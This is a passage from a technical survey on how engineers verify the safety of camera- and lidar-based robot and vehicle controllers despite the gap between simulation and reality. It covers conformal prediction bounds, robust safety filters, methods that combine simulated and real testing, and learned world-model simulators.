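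The size of modern translators is a more immediate obstacle. Akinwande and colleagues could not fit the verification problem for an earlier colour surrogate, with 3.86 million parameters, in the memory of an NVIDIA H100, a data-centre processor. They instead verified a surrogate with fewer than 29,000 parameters. Diffusion translators are far larger than either, and a proof would also have to cover their repeated steps and random starting noise. None of the verification studies discussed here includes a translator.

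If engineers used the translator only in training, the deployed policy receives untranslated camera images. A proof over rendered images then does not show how the policy will behave on the road, because it covers neither the translated images from training nor the real ones. It could also understate the policy's safety, since a policy trained on realistic images may fail on plain renders, as the model car's camera-only network did. A proof over translated renders would be more relevant but still need evidence that the real images, or the actions they trigger, fall within its bounds.

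### Other ways to replace the camera

Geng and colleagues removed the latent variables. Their surrogate, a *deterministic world model*, generates exactly one image for each state. They trained it to reproduce the simulator's images, giving extra weight to pixels that affect the controller's action, and to make the controller act as it would on the original image. In one task, driving a car up a hill, adding this second goal cut the average error in the action from 0.248 to 0.018, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across the four simulated tasks, the bounds on the safety margin were 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a GAN.

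Training on actions makes sense because the weaker condition requires actions to match. But training reduces the average error, while the condition applies to the worst case. A surrogate with one image per state also does not account for changes in light or weather. The proof can cover such changes only because its bounds are loose. Dividing the cells more finely tightens the bounds, so a more precise proof may cover fewer real images.

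Estornell and colleagues avoid learned surrogates, which they note may not generate every image the controller could receive. They divide a scene into separate objects, such as the two arms of a double pendulum, and describe how each one moves and rotates in the image as the state changes. They then compute pixel bounds that provably contain every image of the scene. The method works for colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels. At that size, computing the bounds for a single step of the double pendulum took 26 seconds. Someone also has to describe every object and its movement exactly, which is feasible for a drawn pendulum but not for a busy street. The team says that using the method in the real world would require further guarantees about the move from simulation.

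In *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*, Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) take a third approach, which leaves images out of the proof and puts limits on the perception network's output instead. They first run the network on many images and fit a simple formula for its typical estimate in each part of the state space. They then calculate how far an estimate can stray from that formula before the controller makes an unsafe move, and use that distance as the limit. They prove that the real system is safe if every real estimate stays within the limit. The braking car proof has the same form, since it shows that the car stops in time as long as the distance error is at most 2 m.

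This reverses the order of the work, because the proof first establishes how much error the controller can tolerate, and engineers then measure how often the real error exceeds that limit. Hsieh and colleagues made that measurement in simulation, for a lane-keeping car and a robot that drives between rows of corn. In some conditions, more than 90% of the estimates were within the limits, but in others the share was much lower. They warn against reading such a percentage as the probability that the system is safe, because the sampled conditions may not match those on the road.

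The approach particularly suits a system with an image translator, because engineers do not have to analyse the translator's internal workings. They can treat the camera, translator and perception network as a single unit and compare its final estimates with those of a more accurate sensor, such as a precise GPS receiver. They then have to estimate statistically how often the errors exceed the limit. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) combines a proof of this general kind with a check against data from the place where the system will operate.

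### Verified lidar policies on a real robot

Engineers don't need a surrogate if the sensor produces only a few numbers. In *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022) studied a small wheeled robot with seven lidar beams, spaced 30° apart and with a range of 1 m. Its policy also receives the direction and distance to the robot's target, and chooses between moving forward, turning left and turning right. Because the policy has so few inputs, the team could describe a dangerous situation directly, for example as a short reading straight ahead and longer readings to the sides. A verification tool then searched all such readings for one that made the robot drive into the obstacle when it could have turned.

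The team trained 780 policies, each with a success rate of at least 96% during training. The verification tool found that 752 of them could drive into an obstacle in at least one of three situations. The team also checked for three kinds of endless turning on the spot, and only two policies passed all six checks, so high success in simulated training was weak evidence of safety here. A faster search method, which follows the network's gradients towards bad inputs, found 1,421 violations of the collision rules, compared with 2,126 for the verification tool.

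Amir and colleagues then ran policies on the physical robot and confirmed that those the tool had rejected were flawed, which is evidence that its warnings were not false alarms. These runs don't show whether the tool also passes unsafe policies. Testing that would require long real trials of the two policies that passed.

The collision checks also cover only a single decision, so passing them does not guarantee a safe journey. The checks for endless turning cover several decisions, but they assume that the robot turns by exactly 30° each time, so that each beam gets the same reading its neighbour had before the turn. A real robot turns slightly more or less than that, which could break a predicted loop or create one that the checks did not cover.

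Even for lidar, a proof about readings does not cover obstacles that the sensor misses. At a range of 1 m, neighbouring beams are about 52 cm apart, so a chair leg can stand between them undetected. *ROVER* (2025), which verifies policies for the same type of robot, uses 24 lidar points over the same half-circle, which narrows the gap to about 14 cm if the points are evenly spaced. More beams do not help detect a surface that returns no light. If the robot's software treats a missing return as open space, a robot whose policy passes every check can still drive into a glass door.

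## Can the gap between simulator and reality be measured tightly enough to carry a guarantee across?

Proofs about camera-driven controllers assume some limit on how far the real machine departs from the model. Engineers can try to measure that limit by recording how far real behaviour departs from the simulator's predictions. They then widen the model to allow departures of that size and prove that the widened model is safe.

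Suppose tests of the braking car show that its real brakes always achieve at least 7.5 m/s², compared with 8 in the simulator, and that its network never overestimates distance by more than 1 m. From 20 m/s, the car may need 26.7 m to stop, but if it brakes at a reading of 27 m, it may have only 26 m left. The proof fails for the widened model, so the engineers raise the trigger to 28 m. The car then has at least 27 m left when it starts braking, and it stops with at least 0.3 m to spare.

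Nobody can test every state, action and image, so a measured limit on the gap holds only with some probability and only in conditions like those of the tests. Within those conditions, the approach has worked on a few small robots. It offers little protection against weather that the measurements didn't include.

### Measuring errors in motion

Akella, Ubellacker and Ames (2022), in *Safety-Critical Controller Verification via Sim2Real Gap Quantification*, measured the gap on a four-legged robot and on a small wheeled robot at the Robotarium, a shared laboratory at Georgia Tech. Their model of both was a point with a position and a heading that can move forwards or backwards and turn. The measurement had five steps:

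1. Drive the robot to within 0.1 m of a randomly chosen position and record exactly where it is and which way it faces.
2. Choose a random command, consisting of a speed and a turning rate.
3. Give that command to the robot, and to the model from the same starting state.
4. After one model step (0.033 seconds for the wheeled robot, 0.1 seconds for the quadruped), calculate how far the robot's state is from the model's prediction.
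5. Repeat the test N times and keep the largest difference, Λ.

For the wheeled robot, the largest difference across 600 tests, Λ, was 0.198 in a measure that combines position and heading. This gives 95% confidence that at most 0.5% of new random tests would exceed Λ. The bound fails only if all 600 tests fell below the difference that 0.5% of random tests exceed, and the chance of this is 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 5%. For the quadruped, which had 100 tests, the same calculation gives 95% confidence that at most 3% of new tests would exceed its Λ.

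The widened model adds an unknown disturbance d to each predicted step:

s′ = f_sim(s, a) + d, where ‖d‖ ≤ Λ

Here f_sim is the original model and a is the command. Akella and colleagues ran candidate controllers in this model among randomly placed obstacles, drawing a new random d at every step. They accepted a controller once 300 sampled runs gave 95% confidence that at least 99% of such runs were safe. Without retuning, the accepted controllers completed all 40 runs on the real wheeled robot and all ten on the real quadruped.

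The measured limit does not formally guarantee those real runs, though, because it covers one step and a run could last 200. If the error had an independent 0.5% chance of exceeding Λ at each step, about 63% of 200-step runs would exceed it at least once. The limit also applies to positions and commands drawn at random, whereas in a real run the controller chooses them.

Because the random disturbances tend to cancel out, the simulated runs can miss the effect of a consistent error. A robot that always pulls to the left could stay within Λ at every step and still end up far from its predicted position. A proof that allowed the worst disturbance at every step would cover such a robot, but it would probably fail with a Λ this large, because a command can turn the model of the wheeled robot by at most 0.10 radians and move it by at most 7 mm in one step.

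The gap also depends on the surroundings. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) compared a walking quadruped with its simulator in several environments, and its procedure could distinguish the environments by the size of the gap. Engineers would therefore have to measure the gap again for a new kind of ground.

### A limit that varies with state and action

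A single Λ has to be large enough for the worst state, so it is too cautious elsewhere. A car's model might be nearly exact while the car coasts and poor under hard braking. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, replace Λ with a function γ(s, a), which limits the error separately for each state and action:

| average simulated next state − model's next state | ≤ γ(s, a)

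The inequality applies to each component of the state, such as position or heading. Despite the paper's title, a detailed simulator with random noise stands in for reality, and the model it is compared with is a short set of equations. The team assumes the simulator is close to the real machine and leaves measurements on real data to future work.

To find γ, the team covers the state space with closely spaced sample states. For each sample state and each permitted action, they run the simulator 1,000 times, average the results and compare the average with the model. They fit a simple formula that lies above all the measured differences, then add two allowances:

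γ = fitted formula + L × spacing + δ

The term L × spacing covers states between the samples, assuming that results change at a rate of at most L. The term δ covers the error from averaging a limited number of runs. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that an average of n runs is off by more than δ is at most the variance divided by nδ². The team estimated L and the variance from data, so the guarantee depends on those estimates.

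In one case study, a simulated TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, had to reach a target among obstacles. A controller from the team's earlier method, which ignored the simulator's randomness, crashed in 44 of 1,000 runs from the same starting point. The new controller, which had a stated guarantee of 95.95%, didn't crash in 1,000 runs. In the other case study, a simulated pendulum stayed within its permitted range on average, and the stated guarantee was 93.8%.

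The 95.95% figure needs some caution. With the published variance of 0.007, a δ of 0.01 and 1,000 runs, Chebyshev's inequality allows a 7% chance of error in one of the terms. The paper lists 0.28%, which would require a δ of 0.05. The proof also applies the inequality to one state and action at a time, then uses the result as if it held for all of them at once. The limit is also wide, allowing a position error of about 0.11 m per step along each axis, although the robot can travel only 0.01 m in that time. The fitted formula accounts for about 0.01 m of the 0.11 m, and nearly all the rest is an allowance for limited data.

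The function γ also limits only the average motion. Suppose a car stops 2 m short of an obstacle in half its runs and needs 1 m more road than it has in the other half. On average it stops 0.5 m short, but it crashes in half its runs. Sangeerth and colleagues plan to work on guarantees for individual runs.

Both methods compare motions using the robot's exact position and heading, not images, so glare that makes a network misjudge distance would not change Λ or γ.

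### A bound from 100 real frames

When the sensor is a camera, engineers can measure the error in the network's output, which may be a single number, instead of modelling the image. *Conformal prediction* is a statistical method that turns these measurements into a bound on the error.

Suppose an engineer collects 100 real frames, uses an accurate lidar to find the true distance in each, and sorts the network's errors from smallest to largest. If the 96th is 1.4 m, the error on a new frame will be at most 1.4 m with 95% probability, provided the new frame comes from the same conditions. Its error is then equally likely to take any of the 101 places in the combined ranking, so the chance that it takes one of the first 96 is 96/101, or just over 95%. With K frames and a permitted risk of δ, the engineer uses the error ranked (K + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up, as the bound.

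This method works for any network, any pattern of errors and any number of pixels. A 95% bound needs at least 19 frames, and a 99.9% bound needs at least 999. But consecutive frames from one drive share the same light, road and weather, so a hundred of them can't replace frames from a hundred drives.

The 95% is also an average over all the sets of frames the engineer might have collected. In *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024) explain how the true coverage varies from one set to another. With 100 frames, it typically differs from 95% by about two percentage points.

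A more serious weakness for safety is that the bound can miss an entire hazard. Suppose four of the 100 frames show low sun and have the four largest errors, each about 3 m. They rank 97th to 100th, so they don't affect the 96th error. The network's error could exceed the bound in every low-sun frame without contradicting the guarantee. Lindemann and colleagues point out that nobody can guarantee the same coverage for each individual input without further assumptions. Engineers can calculate a separate bound for low sun, but they need at least 19 low-sun frames to reach 95% coverage.

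### From frames to whole runs

The bound must hold until the car has stopped, which took up to 238 frames in the braking benchmark described earlier. If the bound has a 5% chance of failing at each frame, those chances add up to 1,190%, which gives no guarantee for the whole stop. Dividing a total risk of 5% equally among the frames leaves 0.021% for each. A bound that strict requires at least 4,759 calibration samples, and with exactly that many it equals the largest error among them.

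Scoring whole runs is usually better. The engineer records 100 complete runs, keeps the largest error from each, and takes the 96th smallest as the bound. With 95% probability, no frame in a new run will have an error above that bound. *Control Barrier–Value Functions under Partial Observability* (2026) uses this method and notes that the errors within a run may depend on one another. The bound therefore still holds when glare lasts for a whole approach, as long as such runs are as common in the calibration data as on the road. The engineer needs to know the true state throughout every calibration run.

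A network may also miss the obstacle and give no distance. *Predictive Semantic Safety* (2026) counts a missing prediction as an infinite error. If that happens in five of 100 runs, the 96th smallest error is infinite, so no finite 95% bound exists. Leaving those runs out would produce a reassuring bound that excludes the most dangerous failures.

*Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) uses such bounds in a proof. The paper divides the possible states into regions and gives each region its own bound and a share of the 5% risk. It then computes every state the system could reach if its errors stayed within those bounds. The proof contains no images, so it needs no perception surrogate.

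In a simulated test, a network estimated the position of a car on a hill from blurred images of 400 × 600 pixels. Bounds calculated from 1,500 runs held throughout 95.2% of 2,000 new ones. With seven regions, the computed ranges of states were 21% narrower in total than with the best bound that varied only with time, but verification took 256 hours instead of 48.

Guarantees are harder to obtain when the controller plans by predicting future images. *Pixels to Proofs* (2026) bounds the errors of a model that predicts these images in compressed form. The paper used 80,000 to 200,000 recorded transitions per task and set the permitted miss rate at 10% for two tasks and 40% for a third, which involved a rope. The calibration data came from the same expert runs as the training data. Models tend to make smaller errors on data they have trained on, so these bounds may be too narrow.

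### What changed conditions cost

Ordinary conformal prediction fails if a car calibrated in clear weather drives into fog. Lindemann and colleagues give the move from simulation to reality as a typical example of this problem and describe three ways to adapt the method.

*Robust conformal prediction* assumes a limit on how much the distribution of errors has changed. If the new conditions alter the probability of any set of errors by at most 3 percentage points, the engineer can aim for 98% coverage in the old conditions and use the 99th smallest of the 100 errors as the bound instead of the 96th. With a change of 4 points, the bound becomes the largest error, and with 5 points, the target becomes 100% and the bound is infinite, however many frames there are. The engineer also has to choose the limit on the change, and clear-weather frames provide little basis for choosing one for fog.

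*Weighted conformal prediction* avoids much of this extra width when only the mix of conditions changes. If fog makes up 10% of the calibration frames but 30% of those on the road, each foggy frame counts three times as much. The engineer must know these proportions, and the errors within each type of weather must follow the same pattern as in calibration. The calibration set must also contain some foggy frames to reweight.

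*Adaptive conformal prediction* requires no assumption about the conditions. It widens the bound after a frame's error exceeds it and slowly narrows it otherwise, so the miss rate approaches 5% in the long run. But the bound may fail repeatedly in the first minute of fog, when it matters most. The method also requires the true error after each frame, and a car on the road rarely has a second sensor accurate enough to measure it.

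A wide bound can make a controller unusable. *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader-Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (2026) describes a simulated robot that had to keep a leading robot in its camera's view. When the bound was calibrated in easy positions, it was too small near the edge of the view and led to safety violations. Calibrating it in difficult positions made it so large that the safety filter often found no acceptable action, even in easy positions. The paper's method varies the bound with the leader's position.

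### Filters that allow for perception error

A safety filter can use a bound on perception error directly. An ordinary control barrier function b, described earlier, accepts an action only if db/dt ≥ −αb, which assumes that the filter knows the true state. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, replace this condition with a stricter one:

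db/dt − r(A + B‖a‖) ≥ −αb

The filter calculates b and db/dt from the estimated state. The number r is the largest possible error in that estimate, a is the action, and A and B depend on how quickly the terms of the original condition change with the state. If the error never exceeds r, the actions that pass this check keep the machine safe.

Suppose the braking car's speed is known exactly and only the distance is uncertain. The stricter condition then amounts to subtracting r from the computed spare distance. At 20 m/s with 10 m to spare and α = 1 per second, the ordinary filter requires 4 m/s² of braking. With r = 3 m, the stricter filter requires 5.2 m/s². If glare adds 3 m to every reading, the subtraction cancels the error and the car stops in time. On a clear day, the stricter filter makes the car brake earlier and harder than necessary.

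If r is too large, no available action may satisfy the condition. Dean and colleagues calculate how much error the filter can tolerate in each state, and how many training examples a perception model would need near that state to keep its error within that limit. Their software can relax the condition for a penalty so that the filter always has an action to choose, but the strict guarantee does not hold when the condition is relaxed.

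The team tested the filter on a simulated Segway, with the error limit r set to 0.2. They estimated the Segway's position and tilt from a virtual camera using kernel regression, which compares each new image with 800 training images. The ordinary filter let the Segway leave its safe range, while the new one kept it inside, even though the largest error in that run was 0.201, slightly over the limit. They left tests on a real machine for future work.

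The filter needs a limit on the error in every state, not just on the average error. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) gives an example of an unstable system whose perception is perfect except around one point, where an error is enough to send the system further and further off course. A conformal bound on whole runs could supply the limit r, but the filter's guarantee would then hold only with the same probability as that bound.

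### When the robot's own actions change the view

A bound on perception error can stop holding once the controller is changed to account for it. Suppose engineers record a robot's errors as it moves around a room, then enlarge every detected obstacle to allow for them. The robot now takes a wider route and views the furniture from new angles, where its errors may be larger. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2019) addresses a similar problem by designing the controller to stay near states in the training data, where the perception error can be bounded.

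Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, make the bound independent of the route. In each calibration room, they take a large, fixed set of positions and find how much they must enlarge the detected boxes to cover every obstacle visible from each one. The room's score is the largest enlargement needed at any position, and conformal prediction uses these scores to bound the enlargement needed in a new room. The bound covers any route through the sampled positions, provided the new room resembles the calibration rooms and nothing in it moves.

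For a target of 85% safe rooms, this protection required enlarging each box by 0.73 m on every side. Averaging errors over positions, without allowing for a change of route, required only 0.02 m. The robot can recover much of the lost space as it moves, because it treats a place as occupied only if every view so far has shown it as occupied.

The team calibrated both versions in simulation and then tested them on a real quadruped robot in an 8 × 8 m room with 30 chair arrangements. With the larger bound, the robot was safe in 90% of trials, and its successful routes were about as long as those with the smaller bound. With the smaller bound, it mistook occupied space for free space in every trial and hit a chair in half of them.

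The trials are good evidence that a bound on perception error can still hold on a real sensor, at least for furniture indoors. They do not confirm the 85% figure, because a robot that was safe in only 80% of rooms would do this well about one time in eight. The formal guarantee also assumes that the real room and sensor resemble the simulated ones, which the trials support but cannot prove.

### Retraining an image translator

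If the deployed robot uses an image translator, the measured errors come from the camera, translator and perception network together. *Predictive Semantic Safety* requires the whole prediction procedure to stay unchanged during calibration and testing. Retraining the translator changes that procedure, so the old bound no longer applies, even if the new translator is better on average. For example, it might reduce the error in most frames but start drawing distant obstacles too small at dusk.

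Engineers can reuse some of their data by passing the original camera frames through the new translator and recalculating the errors, provided the translator was not trained on those frames. If they compare several translators and keep the one with the smallest bound, they need fresh frames to calculate its final bound, because that translator may just happen to suit the old ones.

Replaying frames is not enough for a bound on whole runs, because the new translator may make the car brake earlier or later, which changes the images it records from then on. Engineers have to drive new calibration runs, or score the worst case over all positions as Dixit and colleagues did. They can keep their measurements of how the car physically responds to each command, because that response doesn't depend on the translator.

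## How much real-world testing is still needed?

Besides measuring perception errors, engineers can use real runs to estimate how often the finished machine fails. If failures are fairly common, simulation can replace some of the real testing. In one set of robot-arm trials, it replaced between a fifth and a quarter of it. Simulation saves much less testing when failures are rare, because only real runs can show how often the simulator misses them.

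### A hundred runs without a failure

If a car completes 100 real runs without failing, engineers can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 3%, because a car with a 3% failure rate would still have about a 5% chance (0.97¹⁰⁰) of completing all 100. In general, n runs without a failure give an upper limit of roughly 3/n. At the same confidence level, engineers need 299 runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 1%, and 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%. A single failure in 100 runs raises the limit from 3% to 4.7%.

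Small trials therefore provide little information about collision rates. In the SPiDR experiments, each policy drove the real race car five times. Five runs without a collision would be compatible with a collision rate of up to 45%. Large trials are slow. On the California test track, 23 runs took half a day, so 2,995 runs would take about 130 half-days. Routine software changes can also make some of the evidence out of date. Practitioners interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* described compressing networks to fit the vehicle's computer and then testing them again in simulation.

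The 3/n rule also assumes that the runs are independent and resemble the conditions of use. If one approach in 20 involves low sun, a representative set of 100 runs contains about five such approaches. Even if all five go well, the failure rate in low sun could still be 45%.

### Adding simulated runs to real ones

SureSim, which Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, combines a few real runs with many simulated ones. Engineers repeat each real run in simulation, measure the average difference between the two results, and use it to correct a much larger simulated average:

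estimated real rate = simulated rate + average of (real − simulated) over the pairs

Suppose a policy fails in 3% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 further situations, tested both ways, it fails in 2% of the simulated runs and 8% of the real ones. The correction is 6 percentage points, so the estimate is 9%. This is higher than the 8% measured on the real machine because the 50 situations were slightly easier than usual for the simulated policy, which failed in 2% of them and 3% of the larger set. (A more efficient version of the method also counts the 50 paired runs in the simulated average, which gives 8.95%.)

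Whether the extra simulation makes the estimate more precise depends on whether the simulated and real failures coincide. The 50 pairs contain one simulated failure and four real ones. If the simulated failure occurred in the same situation as a real one, the standard error (the estimate's typical error) is about 3.4 points, compared with 3.8 using the real runs alone. The 50 pairs then give as precise an estimate as about 64 real runs. If the simulated failure occurred where the real machine succeeded, the standard error rises to 4.4 points, and the engineers would have done better to ignore the simulator, even though the failure rates are the same in both cases. These figures are rough because they rest on only five failures.

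The method helps only if the difference between real and simulated results varies less than the real results do. If both sets of results vary equally, their correlation has to be above 0.5. Running more simulations cannot compensate for a low correlation, because the uncertainty in the correction depends on the number of paired real and simulated results.

Badithela and colleagues tested SureSim on a real robot arm that picked up and moved objects. They collected about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and made a 3D model of each from a single photograph. They scored each run from 0 (no grasp) to 1 (complete success). The first policy had learned to pick up only a tomato, and they tested it on the other objects. Its real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. With 60 pairs of real and simulated runs and 700 extra simulated objects, SureSim reduced the width of the range of plausible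 average scores from 0.187 to 0.16 and the number of real trials needed by over 25%. For a more general policy, with a correlation of 0.59, it reduced the number of real trials by over 20%.

The method saved no real-world testing when the team left out the most difficult of the general policy's four starting positions. The robot did well from the other three, and the simulator could not predict the small differences that remained, so the correlation between simulated and real results dropped to about −0.05. A policy that is nearly ready for deployment may well be in the same position, because its obvious weaknesses are gone and its remaining failures depend on details that the simulator lacks.

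### Why rare failures still need real runs

SureSim's trials measured task scores, which vary a lot from run to run. A rare collision is harder to deal with. Every real failure either also occurs in simulation or is a case of false confidence, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + rate of false confidence

Simulation can measure the first term on the right to any precision. The second term requires pairs, so the 3/n rule applies to it. If 100 pairs contain no case of false confidence, the true rate of false confidence could still be almost 3%, and a million more simulated runs would not change that. Engineers can do better only by assuming something about where the simulator is reliable.

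The same limit applies to a large fleet. *The Waymo World Model* (Waymo, 2026) reports nearly 200 million fully autonomous miles on real roads and billions in virtual worlds. If a certain type of crash had never happened in 200 million real miles, its rate would be below about 1.5 per 100 million miles, assuming the software and conditions had stayed the same. The virtual miles could lower that limit only with evidence about how often virtual and real outcomes differ.

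Simulation can help engineers choose which real runs to make. In *importance sampling*, they test dangerous conditions more often than those conditions occur, then give each result less weight to compensate. If low sun is the main danger in simulation, they might use it in 50 of 100 real runs, although it occurs in only one approach in 20. Each failure in low sun then counts as a tenth of a failure. This gives a much better estimate of the risk from low sun, but leaves only 50 runs for all other conditions. If none of those runs fails, the upper limit on the failure rate in those conditions is 5.8%. The overall limit is therefore higher than with 100 ordinary runs, unless the engineers trust simulated results that show no danger in clear weather.

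### Betting on the next real run

Mahboob, Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation*, use simulators in another way. Their method never averages simulated scores with real ones. It uses the simulators to decide how much weight each real run should get:

1. Before a real run, combine the predictions of several simulators into an expected score.
2. Bet that the real score will be above the current estimate if the prediction is higher, or below it if the prediction is lower. The bet, b, is a number from 0 to 1. It is larger when the prediction is further from the current estimate and when the predicted scores vary less.
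3. Make the real run. An imaginary sum of money, the *wealth*, starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + bY. Y is the distance between the real score and the current estimate, counted as negative if the bet was wrong.
4. Update the estimate, which is the average of all real scores so far, weighted by their bets.
5. Give more influence to the simulators that predicted the score well.

Suppose the current estimate is 0.3 and the simulators predict 0.4. The method bets 0.5 that the next real score will be higher than the estimate. If that score is 0.5, Y (the score minus the estimate) is 0.2, and the wealth grows by the bet times Y, or 10%.

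The first of the method's three theorems shows that the weighted average has a smaller expected squared error than a plain one exactly when the weights reduce the variance by more than the square of any bias they introduce. If the scores vary by the same amount whatever their weight, there is no reduction, because equal weights already give the lowest variance. The second theorem shows that a classic gambling rule, which sets each bet in proportion to the expected gain divided by the variance, approximately gives the best weights. The rule requires the true average, which the engineers are trying to find, so in practice they use the simulators' predictions instead.

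The third theorem provides a check on those predictions. If the bets have no real advantage, the final wealth has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20 and at most a 1% chance of reaching 100. Growing wealth is therefore evidence that the simulators carry useful information, but Mahboob and colleagues warn that the wealth is not the probability that the weighted estimate beats a plain average.

The bets shrink when the estimate is close to the prediction, so the estimate tends to stay there. This helps if the prediction is good but does harm if it is wrong. On a real arm that had to move a small bucket 102 mm, most sets of simulated predictions gave smaller errors than plain averaging, particularly in later runs, but a deliberately biased set did not help. The "simulators" in this test were simple probability distributions with no model of the arm. The team did not test simulators with detailed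 visual sensing.

The method cannot reveal rare failures that never occur in the real runs. If 100 real runs contain no failure, every real score is zero, and so is any weighted average of them.

### A bound for rooms the robot has not visited

An earlier project, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (2022), tried to guarantee safety in new surroundings before the robot entered them. Hsu, Ren and colleagues trained a robot to navigate indoors by camera using two policies. One pursued the goal, and a backup policy took over when the first policy's action looked unsafe. The backup policy learned a reachability value of the kind described earlier. The "Sim" stage of training produced a varied collection of policies. The "Lab" stage refined them in more realistic surroundings, with the backup policy preventing unsafe exploration. In the "Real" stage, the robot was deployed in unfamiliar rooms.

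The guarantee came from a *PAC-Bayes* bound, which limits how much worse a randomly chosen policy can do in new rooms than in the training rooms. A standard form is

average safety in new rooms ≥ average safety in N training rooms − √( (K + ln(2√N/δ)) / 2N )

K measures how far the second stage moved the collection of policies from its starting point, and δ is the permitted chance that the bound is wrong. With 1,000 rooms, K = 10 and δ = 1%, the subtracted term is about 0.10. A robot that was safe in 95% of the training rooms would then be guaranteed safe in at least 85% of new ones. The first stage matters because K stays low only if the second stage makes small changes.

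The bound holds only if the new rooms come from the same distribution as the training rooms. If the training rooms are rendered, the bound covers other rendered rooms, and the move to a real camera needs separate evidence. Hsu and colleagues tested the approach on a real four-legged robot in indoor spaces and reported that it generalised well. Such trials can support the assumption that real rooms resemble the training rooms, but a few dozen of them cannot confirm a bound much tighter than the 3/n rule allows.

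### Repeating simulated failures on the real machine

Simulation is more reliable for finding failures than for ruling them out. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026), four of six drone faults found in simulation also occurred in field tests. The other two came from differences between the simulated and real behaviour of the drone's flight boundary and emergency procedures. The drone faults were in software logic, which a simulator can reproduce without realistic images. *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation* (Goel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) searched for object shapes that made a simulated arm fail, and confirmed that the failures also occurred on a real arm.

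Evidence from a camera-driven robot is less reassuring. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026) tested small image changes on a simulated robot and then on the physical one. Simulation caught about two-thirds of the changes that made the physical robot leave its permitted area, but missed 28. Testing only the simulated failures on the real robot would not have found those 28. A sensible plan for real testing therefore also includes some randomly chosen changes that passed in simulation.

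Predictions can also help decide where to collect new data. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues, in *Predictive Red Teaming*, edited camera images to imitate 12 unusual conditions and used an anomaly detector to predict how often a policy would succeed in each. Over more than 500 real trials, the predicted success rates differed from the real ones by an average of less than 19 percentage points. Extra training in the conditions with the lowest predicted success rates improved performance two- to sevenfold. An average error near 19 points is acceptable for choosing where to collect data, but far too large for checking a 3% failure rate.

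### Learned video simulators

Building a conventional simulator for each new task takes a lot of work. *World models*, video models that predict what a camera would record after each action, avoid much of this work because they learn from recordings.

Wang, Syed and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation*, built such models from about 600 recordings per real task, which one person collected in around six hours. The models can run for more than ten minutes at 15 frames a second on a consumer graphics card. The team tested four types of policy at several stages of training on four tasks, such as threading a rope through clips and sweeping up small pieces. Policies that scored well in the model also tended to score well on the real robot, and the team describes the correlations as strong. In three of the four tasks, scores were slightly higher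 in the model than in reality.

Those tests used 20 starting positions per task, all drawn from the same distribution as the model's training data. They therefore show how well the model predicts performance in familiar situations, but safety tests often concern unfamiliar ones.

*Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports an even closer match between predicted and real success rates, with a correlation of 0.983 across six general-purpose robot policies, each tested in 90 real sessions. But the world model received each policy's sequence of actions along with the first image, so the policies did not have to react to the generated frames. The test therefore did not show whether errors in those frames would have changed the policies' actions.

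A person or program also has to decide whether each generated video shows a success. *Physical AI* points out that even an accurately predicted failure may be scored as a success. Suppose a policy fails in 3% of runs, and an automatic judge passes 10% of failures and rejects 2% of successes. The measured failure rate is then 4.6%, and more than 40% of the recorded failures are really successes. The same error rates would hardly affect a comparison between policies that succeed 50% and 80% of the time.

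### Ranking policies and measuring failure rates

A high correlation between simulated and real results is good evidence that a simulator can help developers choose the best of several policies, but weak evidence about failure rates. Suppose five policies fail in 2%, 4%, 6%, 8% and 10% of real runs, and in 0.2%, 0.4%, 0.6%, 0.8% and 1% of simulated runs. The simulator ranks the policies perfectly and the correlation is exactly 1, but the simulated failure rates are all ten times too low. If the safety limit is 1%, all five policies pass in simulation even though their real failure rates exceed the limit.

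*PrimeSim* (2026) compared world models with a conventional simulator, which stood in for reality. One model, built as a baseline, predicted success rates that had a correlation of 0.91 with the simulator's across eight policies. Yet its predictions for the three best policies were 12 to 18 percentage points too low. PrimeSim's own model ranked all eight correctly, with an average error of 2.8 points. That error is small for policies that succeed in 29% to 85% of runs, but for a policy that fails in 3% of runs, an error of the same size could almost double the measured failure rate or reduce it to nearly zero.

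*Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) notes that a simulator tuned on familiar policies may misrank a new policy that reaches new situations or exploits an error in the model. Safety tuning could easily produce such a policy, since it teaches the robot to take different routes.

A world model can also predict the right number of failures but place them at the wrong stage of the task. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) ran the same robot policies in seven world models and in a conventional simulator that served as the reference, and recorded how and at which stage each run failed. The world model that best predicted differences in success between policies had a correlation with the reference of 0.60 for success rates but only 0.05 for the stages at which policies failed. Repeated runs in the reference simulator had correlations of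 0.94 and 0.90, so random variation explains little of this gap. In one task, where the robot had to arrange blocks by size, it failed to grasp the small block in 66% of reference runs. In one world model, it failed to do so in only 6% of runs and most failures came at a later stage, which would have led an engineer relying on that model to try to fix the wrong part of the policy.

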